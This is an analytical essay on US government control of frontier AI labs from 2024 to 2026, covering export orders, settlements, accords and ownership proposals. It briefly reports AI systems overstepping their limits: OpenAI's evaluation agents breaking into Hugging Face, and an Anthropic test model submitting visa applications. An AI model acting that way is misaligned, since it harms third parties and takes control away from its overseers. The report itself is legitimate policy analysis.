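The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations let Commerce require a license before someone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Foreign persons include an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, but not citizens or permanent residents. On Commerce's reading, letting that engineer use Fable in San Francisco was the same as exporting Fable to India.

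Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would need. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It's unclear whether using a model counts as releasing it. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never sees the model's weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

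Commerce could answer that access gives away the technology indirectly. A foreign lab can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

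Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks. That would be a reason to control dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world.

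Rozenshtein nonetheless thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". According to S&P Global (2026), the head of Commerce's export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had needed to. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

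### The settlement

The models came back in two stages. On 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed offline, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

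Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested its safeguards and agreed that both the old and new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department needed to restrict the model. But this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI might have put it differently.

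Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement described its commitments in more detail and included some that don't appear in published accounts of the letter.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as reported | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for testing |
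| Releases | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security |
| Malicious activity | Report it to the government | Notify officials about misuse and share threat reports before publication |
| Resources | None reported | Provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work |
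| Industry standards | None reported | Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier labs |

Other reported terms are less certain. The press reported during the talks that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts think such safeguards are impossible, and the published terms don't include a promise to provide them. Politico reported that the two sides would jointly write a framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic later announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed.

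Lutnick also wrote in his letter that Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. For nearly two years, Anthropic had voluntarily given the government models to test before release. The threat of a new license requirement matters more than most of the individual terms because Anthropic now has to keep working with officials on releases or risk losing the right to sell to foreigners. The settlement doesn't say that Anthropic needs permission for each new model, so it falls short of a standing veto. But the government has shown that it can stop a release, and it has set no criteria for doing so again.

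### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a contract for classified work and far better relations with the administration than Anthropic had. Sam Altman sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit in France five days after the order against Anthropic. Yet OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first because the government asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Altman said that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

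Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement that fits this release, though it doesn't name the developer. The company had shown the model's capabilities to the government beforehand and told officials which partners would take part. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

Lutnick never sent OpenAI a directive, so the two labs were treated differently. But Anthropic also received a request first, to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the directive came after it declined. A government request is harder to refuse when officials have just shut down a competitor's model. One person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the order created "a de-facto licensing regime", and OpenAI's release two weeks later looks like an early example of one.

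None of these accounts mentions a similar request to Google, though all were written by mid-July. Anthropic has also kept later versions of Mythos restricted. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says Mythos 5.1 was available only to a small set of vetted organizations. The page doesn't attribute this to the government, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos before anyone ordered it to.

### Did cooperation end the control, or help to cause it?

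Lutnick thinks cooperation ended the order. When Axios asked him in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). The controls did loosen as Anthropic made its commitments, which the forestalling view predicts. A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

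That defense of cooperation is weaker than it sounds. If Anthropic had paused access when officials asked, users would have lost the model anyway, and the government would have got what it wanted without an order. Anthropic's extensive earlier cooperation also hadn't prevented the directive. The company had given notice of the launch, let the government test the safeguards, submitted a list of customers for approval and cut off the Korean carrier. And officials had reasons of their own to settle, including the lawsuit and the damage a long ban would do to confidence in American AI. Lawfare argued that even the short ban reduced trust in American labs abroad.

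The view that cooperation hastens nationalization has better evidence from before the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, as saying that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". An administration official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government, so a product that Anthropic itself had declared too dangerous to sell became the standard for intervention.

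The customer lists are better evidence than the rhetoric. In the spring Anthropic voluntarily showed officials whom it planned to supply. When it added names without waiting for approval, officials treated this as a breach of trust. Between 26 and 30 June, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a license only to organizations on a list that Lutnick controlled. That requirement lasted only a few days, but it turned a voluntary consultation into a condition of access, which is close to what the hastening view predicts. The NSA's reported role also supports that view, since Anthropic had allowed the agency to use the model and the agency pushed early for controls, but this rests on one newspaper's account.

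The models' capabilities might explain all of this, regardless of cooperation. A government that learned of a model with Mythos's hacking skills would probably have wanted a say over its release even if Anthropic had never briefed anyone. OpenAI's experience supports this, because it had very different political relations from Anthropic's but also had to limit a new model within the same month. But OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials too, so its case doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of cooperation. Capability also doesn't explain very well why Fable was the target. If Anthropic's tests are right, models still on the market could do everything Fable had done in Amazon's report.

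Hostility toward Anthropic may partly explain why the order was so severe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. The quick settlement suggests that punishment wasn't the main aim, at least for Bessent and Lutnick, who could have prolonged the dispute.

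The models' capabilities probably explain why the government wanted some control over them, and Anthropic's earlier cooperation probably affected how and when the government took it. The NSA's internal assessments could help test this. Cooperation supplied much of the case for the order if the agency relied on Anthropic's briefings and its own use of Mythos, but mattered less if the agency had reached the same view from other intelligence. Seeing the undisclosed terms would also help, because if they mostly repeat what Anthropic was already doing, its new promises can't have changed Lutnick's mind.

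The most useful comparison would be with a lab that released an equally capable model without telling the government beforehand. If that lab received an equally harsh order, it would suggest that capability was enough to prompt one. Even a few such comparisons could miss cases where a lab delays a model after a private call from an official, because there may be no order or announcement. A single public confrontation can't show how often that happens.

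## The record of US powers over frontier labs, 2024 to 2026

The Fable 5 order was one of more than a dozen steps that federal bodies took between 2024 and 2026 to increase or reduce their involvement with the frontier labs. Most of the others were milder, and in some the government gave up powers. The full list is a better guide than a single dispute to whether cooperation with the government leads to government control.

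The steps in the table are customer (1), inspector (2), veto holder (3), director (4) and owner (5). The trigger is the event that best explains a measure's timing: cooperation, refusal, an incident, a capability jump or party politics. The choice of trigger is a judgement call, and a few of the labels are open to dispute.

| Date | Measure | Does it bind the labs? | Step | Labs covered | Immediate trigger |
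|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden uses the DPA to require reports on powerful models | Yes, until January 2025 | 2 | Developers of the largest models | Capability jump |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | No | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cooperation |
| October 2024 | National security memorandum on AI | No, it instructs agencies | 1 and 2 | None directly | Capability jump |
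| November 2024 | A congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project-like program | No, it is advice | 1, with some of 4 | Leading AI and cloud companies | None of the five (rivalry with China) |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | It removes a duty | Down from 2 | Developers of the largest models | Party politics |
| 9 January 2026 | Pentagon requires an "any lawful use" clause | Yes, if they want a contract | 1 | All Pentagon suppliers of AI | Refusal, probably |
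| February to March 2026 | Ban on Anthropic and two supply chain risk designations | Yes, though a court blocked most of it | Below 1 | Anthropic | Refusal |
| 5 May 2026 | New testing agreements with CAISI | No | 2 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Cooperation, after a capability jump |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on early access to models | No | 2 | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Capability jump |
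| 12 June 2026 | Export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, for 18 days | 3 | Anthropic | Incident, then refusal |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | None | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Incidents |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Not so far | 2, if its reporting system works | All frontier labs | Incidents |
| 13 October 2026 | Justice Department task force | No, it directs prosecutors | None | Any company or person using AI | None of the five (presidential policy) |
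| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | No | None | The accord's six signatories | Cooperation |

In 2026, the measures that covered most of the industry were voluntary, and those with legal force mostly applied to Anthropic. The exception is the Pentagon's contract clause, which a lab can avoid by not selling to the Pentagon.

### Compulsory reports and voluntary tests

The Cairo Review recounts that after Biden's order of October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began turning the order's reporting requirements for powerful models and large computing clusters into a regular rule. Its September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports from anyone planning a training run above 10^26 operations, but the bureau hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Linklaters took the revocation as a sign that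 the new administration wanted lighter regulation. The revocation kept a promise in the Republican platform. No lab had refused to report, and nothing had gone wrong with a model.

The voluntary arrangements lasted longer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The agreements survived the change of president and the institute's renaming to CAISI. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, which allow government evaluators to work in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A president can quickly cancel a duty imposed on labs, but nobody had much reason to cancel tests the labs had offered. This gives the hastening view some support, since voluntary access may outlast mandatory access. But the agreements gave CAISI only access, with no power to stop a release.

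The 2024 memorandum in the table consists mostly of instructions to the government itself, as the summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* shows.

The most ambitious proposal of 2024 came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The details pointed to contracts with private companies rather than a government laboratory. The commission wanted the executive branch to have multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The government would have been a very large customer, with some power to make suppliers serve AI projects first. The commission's reason was competition with China, a reason that would have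 applied whether or not any lab cooperated.

### The June order

After Anthropic revealed in April what Mythos could do, the administration began drafting an order on access to such models. It planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other outside users. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30. If jhallard is right that a frontier model falls behind the best commercial ones within three months, a 90-day wait could have taken up most of the time in which a new model was commercially valuable.

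The published text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires nothing of the labs. It tells officials to design a framework through which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
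- work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, which itself comes before the public release, so a lab that follows the whole procedure could wait well over a month to sell its model. The provision on choosing partners resembles what Anthropic was already doing that spring, when it showed officials the list of organizations it wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Anthropic had improvised this step as a courtesy, and within a few months it was part of an executive order, though still optional.

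The NSA director decides which models are covered, in consultation with other officials and based on classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not know exactly where the threshold lies until it asks about a particular model.

The order imposes no penalty on a lab that does not participate. Its firmest duties fall on the government, which must protect the models' confidentiality and guard against theft by insiders. According to Newsday, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step or welcomed it in similar terms.

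The order does not rule out licensing, although many summaries say it does. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in that section should be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit for new models, and Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws already give federal agencies. Ten days after the order, Commerce used one of those laws to require a license for Fable 5. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) was accurate, but it did not protect Anthropic. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

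Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how many lasting measures it set up, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review window. PPC Land (2026) said policy had come full circle, 17 months after Trump abolished Biden's system. That is only roughly right, because Biden required reports about models, whereas Trump asked for the models themselves. The newer arrangement has less legal force but could give officials more information.

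### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August and previewed it to companies on the 4th. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed the framework's existence but wouldn't describe its contents. The White House still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

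People who attended the briefings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither condition. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Fortune (2026) reported that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes the tests more realistic, but officials then raise objections when a delay is most expensive.

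Open models (those whose weights anyone can download) are exempt, but the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Smaller and open-source labs told Fortune they worried that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private, and that customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". If so, the big labs would have a commercial reason to cooperate, unrelated to avoiding a takeover.

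A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the system relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Two months earlier, Commerce's Fable order had shown what could happen to a lab that wasn't in them. That order makes it hard to say how voluntary the framework is for companies, and nobody outside the briefings can check whether its text contains anything more coercive.

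### The accord of 29 September

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible. With Mythos and Fable, officials had worried about what hostile users might do with a model, but in this case the developer had lost control of its own.

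On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered agencies to adopt the term where the law allows.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

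1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

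The phrase about unintended hacking fits the Hugging Face attack closely, which is the main reason for putting incidents in the trigger column.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. None of the four layers lets the government examine a model. The accord therefore doesn't reach even the second step of the scale, although the president signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves.

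A company that breaks the accord breaks no law, since *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a lab that publicly promised an external audit and never held one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

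The accord is close to the Hollywood-style self-regulation that Karp recommended in March. On the forestalling view, six companies offered self-regulation after a frightening summer and got no new rules. But unlike the film studios, which never signed a statement inviting Congress to take over the ratings, the companies agreed to a text saying that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

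### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel office head Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

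The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

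Their public message was much sterner. Stan reports that, within about two weeks of the accord's signing, the leaders warned all "SI companies" that they would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents or inadequate corrections. The accord's four layers include no duty to notify the government, and some developers, including Microsoft, hadn't signed it. The hastening view predicts that officials' demands will expand in this way beyond what companies agreed to. This would be stronger evidence if the Force could penalize companies that don't comply, but so far it doesn't appear able to.

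Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, is also to build the system through which labs report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A lab might reasonably wonder how he would use a candid report about its failures. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

On 3 December the Force met the accord's signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it owns. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. iDNES.cz (2026) gives the same dates, and neither account mentions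 a consequence for missing them. Both dates fall before the Force's 120 days run out, so its members can see whether the companies did what they agreed to before deciding what to recommend.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review (2026), its job is to organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memo mainly targets foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI, so it treats the labs partly as victims to protect.

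The task force could still affect the labs in two ways. First, it has asked federal prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges. National Law Review expects this to slow investigations and give defense lawyers another office to approach, which would help a lab with connections in Washington. Second, the task force will write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors often consider a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it. If they start judging those controls against the accord's four layers, a voluntary promise will gain some legal weight without new legislation.

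### Bills that mention nationalization

In June 2026 The Cairo Review drew attention to a draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The wording seems to have first appeared in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025.

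The 2025 bill would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI systems, and bar developers from deploying a system unless they took part. The program would also draw up options for government oversight in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and would have to consider potential nationalization as one of them. The bill doesn't authorize anyone to take over a lab, but the Cairo Review reasonably treats the mention of nationalization as an early sign of contingency planning.

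The bill's condition is the arrival of superintelligence, regardless of how the labs behave, which fits the idea that capability drives state control. But the program's design fits the view that cooperation hastens nationalization rather well. The same officials would test the models and plan for nationalization, so the information labs provided for safety tests would help the government decide whether and how to take over the labs.

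A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It would severely restrict what labs can build, but unlike Sanders's separate plan for public ownership, it wouldn't give the state the technology. None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under Republican majorities, and that this could change when Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, even if the White House resists.

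### When labs ask for laws

Some of the strongest proposals for state power came from the labs. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* urged Congress to move faster. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that Trump's order of the previous week should have made testing mandatory. The Decoder reports that under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

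Axios ran its story on 10 June. Two days later the government took Anthropic's best model off the market.

OpenAI followed after the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported on 9 September that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. In June, before the attack, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had spoken more generally about developing safety frameworks through democratic institutions.

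Amodei's proposal of 30 November added detail to the design. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. State agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. States could pass stricter rules, and a lab that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued for harm it caused.

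It isn't obvious whether such a request counts as accommodation. In one sense it does, since a lab that asks the government to hold a veto is volunteering for the third step on the scale. If Congress agreed, soft nationalization would have advanced with the industry's support.

A statute could still leave a lab freer than orders like Lutnick's do. Under Amodei's plan, a company could see the threshold in advance, dispute a test result and expect its competitors to face the same rule. A veto with published limits might therefore be an improvement on the powers the government already uses.

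Two things suggest that the requests were not purely self-protection. Amodei made his first detailed proposal before the Fable order, so he can't have been reacting to it, though he had already been through the Pentagon dispute. And a new law would protect labs from arbitrary orders only if it replaced the old powers, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Commerce would lose its ability to send another letter. Amodei wants stronger export controls against China, on chips and on remote access to data centers. A lab could end up subject to both a statutory veto and the improvised one. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic also shows that officials can use a law for purposes its drafters may not have intended.

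The simplest explanation for the requests is competition. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model in research on later ones, while asking Congress to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. A company that waited three months by itself would give its rivals a lead. This motive has little to do with pleasing officials, so the requests are better treated as separate from accommodation. They may still have the same effect, because a power created at a lab's request can remain in force after the lab stops approving of how officials use it.

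The administration has not taken up the offer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. The hastening view assumes that a government will accept powers that labs make easy to accept, but in 2026 the administration mostly declined a large power of this kind.

### Reading the triggers

The table includes several cases in which state control shrank. Trump revoked the reporting duty, officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, Commerce lifted the Fable order, and a federal court blocked most of the measures against Anthropic. At the start of December 2026, no measure in the table placed a legal requirement on every frontier lab. Voluntary arrangements had stayed voluntary, as the forestalling view predicts for labs that cooperate. But this administration dislikes regulation in general, and it might have left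 the labs alone even if they had been less helpful. The new Congress may make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

The reversals weren't complete, however. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", Newsday reported. The government rebuilt part of this power within 17 months of giving it up, so it probably has a lasting reason to want it, most likely the models' growing abilities.

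Incidents seem to have mattered most in the second half of 2026. The accord and the Force both followed the Hugging Face attack. The August framework did too, but the attack can't have caused it, because the June order had already required officials to design it within 60 days. Some of the other matches in the table may be misleading in the same way.

How one disputed case is labeled can also change the result. The Fable order came after Amazon reported a jailbreak and Anthropic then refused to withdraw the model. If the order is coded as a response to an incident (the jailbreak), it suggests that the state takes control when models frighten it. If it is coded as a response to a refusal, like the Pentagon's ban, then the two harshest measures of the year both fell on a lab that had refused the government, as Karp would have predicted.

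Cooperation is the hardest trigger to code. A testing agreement is itself a form of cooperation, so listing cooperation as its cause is nearly circular. Earlier cooperation can also help cause the response to an incident, as it may have with Fable, but labeling the trigger "incident" leaves that out.

Finally, a table of measures can't include those that officials considered and dropped because a lab had already agreed to what they wanted. The 90-day draft is known only because its contents became public. If cooperation does prevent state control, most of its successes would leave no record to list in the table.

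## Proposals for government shares and public ownership

None of the measures in the table above gave the government a share of a frontier lab, but it has taken stakes in many companies in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and calls the number unprecedented. In October 2026, Trump said he might add stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Proposals for public ownership of the labs range from a 5% stake to the whole company, and differ in how much control the shares would give officials.

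### The Intel deal

In August 2025 Trump called on the chief executive of chipmaker Intel, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government was buying a stake in Intel, and said he had suggested 10% and Tan had agreed. The government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel's common stock and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

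The government acquired a tenth of Intel without new funding. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) explains that the administration used grants already promised to Intel, partly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Those grants had not originally required Intel to give up shares. The government has gained a lot from the deal. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the stake's value at up to $61 billion before a selloff reduced it to about $41 billion.

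In many of the other deals, the company got a loan, a supply agreement or debt relief. A frontier lab is harder to tempt this way. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion from investors in November without such help. The main thing the government can offer a lab is better treatment.

The legal basis for these stakes is uncertain. Congress authorized the 2008 bank rescues, but Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News that Congress hadn't approved Trump's investments. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) reports that Republican Representative Warren Davidson has introduced a bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, that would write the practice into law and expand it. The bill would also renew the Defense Production Act.

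### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI proposed a public share in AI before Trump or Senator Sanders took up the idea in June. In a policy paper earlier in 2026, it suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI produces. Altman also pitched public participation to Trump, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

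On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner in the industry. The next day Chen (2026) reported discussions about OpenAI in particular, with no final terms, in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. On 10 June Trump said he would invite "12 or 15 executives" to talk about giving something back.

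The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes an estimate that the stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others would make similar contributions. The aim was to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration", as quoted in Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack*. Techdirt described it as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

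Divided among about 340 million Americans, OpenAI's contribution of $42.6 billion in shares would be worth $125 each. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. On its own, the contribution would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI, though it might do more to improve OpenAI's relations with the White House.

Officials also disagreed about what to do with any shares. TAG24 cites a Semafor report that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump accounts" for American children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Trump had ordered a plan for such a fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that the government still had not set one up.

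In an October interview with TIME, Trump said "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he defended the Intel purchase as something he had done "for the country". In late November, he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He also said he worried that buying Nvidia shares might expose the government to charges of insider trading.

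Accounts of Anthropic's role differ. CoinGape relays a July Reuters report in which a source said the company hadn't discussed government ownership with the administration. But in June, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited reports of preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Amodei has generally preferred taxes as a way to share the industry's wealth. In his June essay, he suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor.

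### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a share ten times as large as the one OpenAI reportedly offered, with voting rights. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 4825 on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued stock. A lab with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the business. Whenever the company later issued stock, even to pay employees, it would owe enough new shares to keep the Treasury's stake at 50%.

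The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. The bill covers developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, along with data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics, so the tax would apply to Nvidia as well as the labs. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business first.

Seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One would represent labor and another public safety or national security. The commission would cast the public's votes and appoint as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them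 for it.

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. This is 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided by the population. (If the same companies gave 5% of their stock instead of half, the payment would be about $100.)

It is unclear where the $350 billion would come from. The fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would need to distribute about $700 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. Chipmakers earn much more, but Sanders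 acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable.

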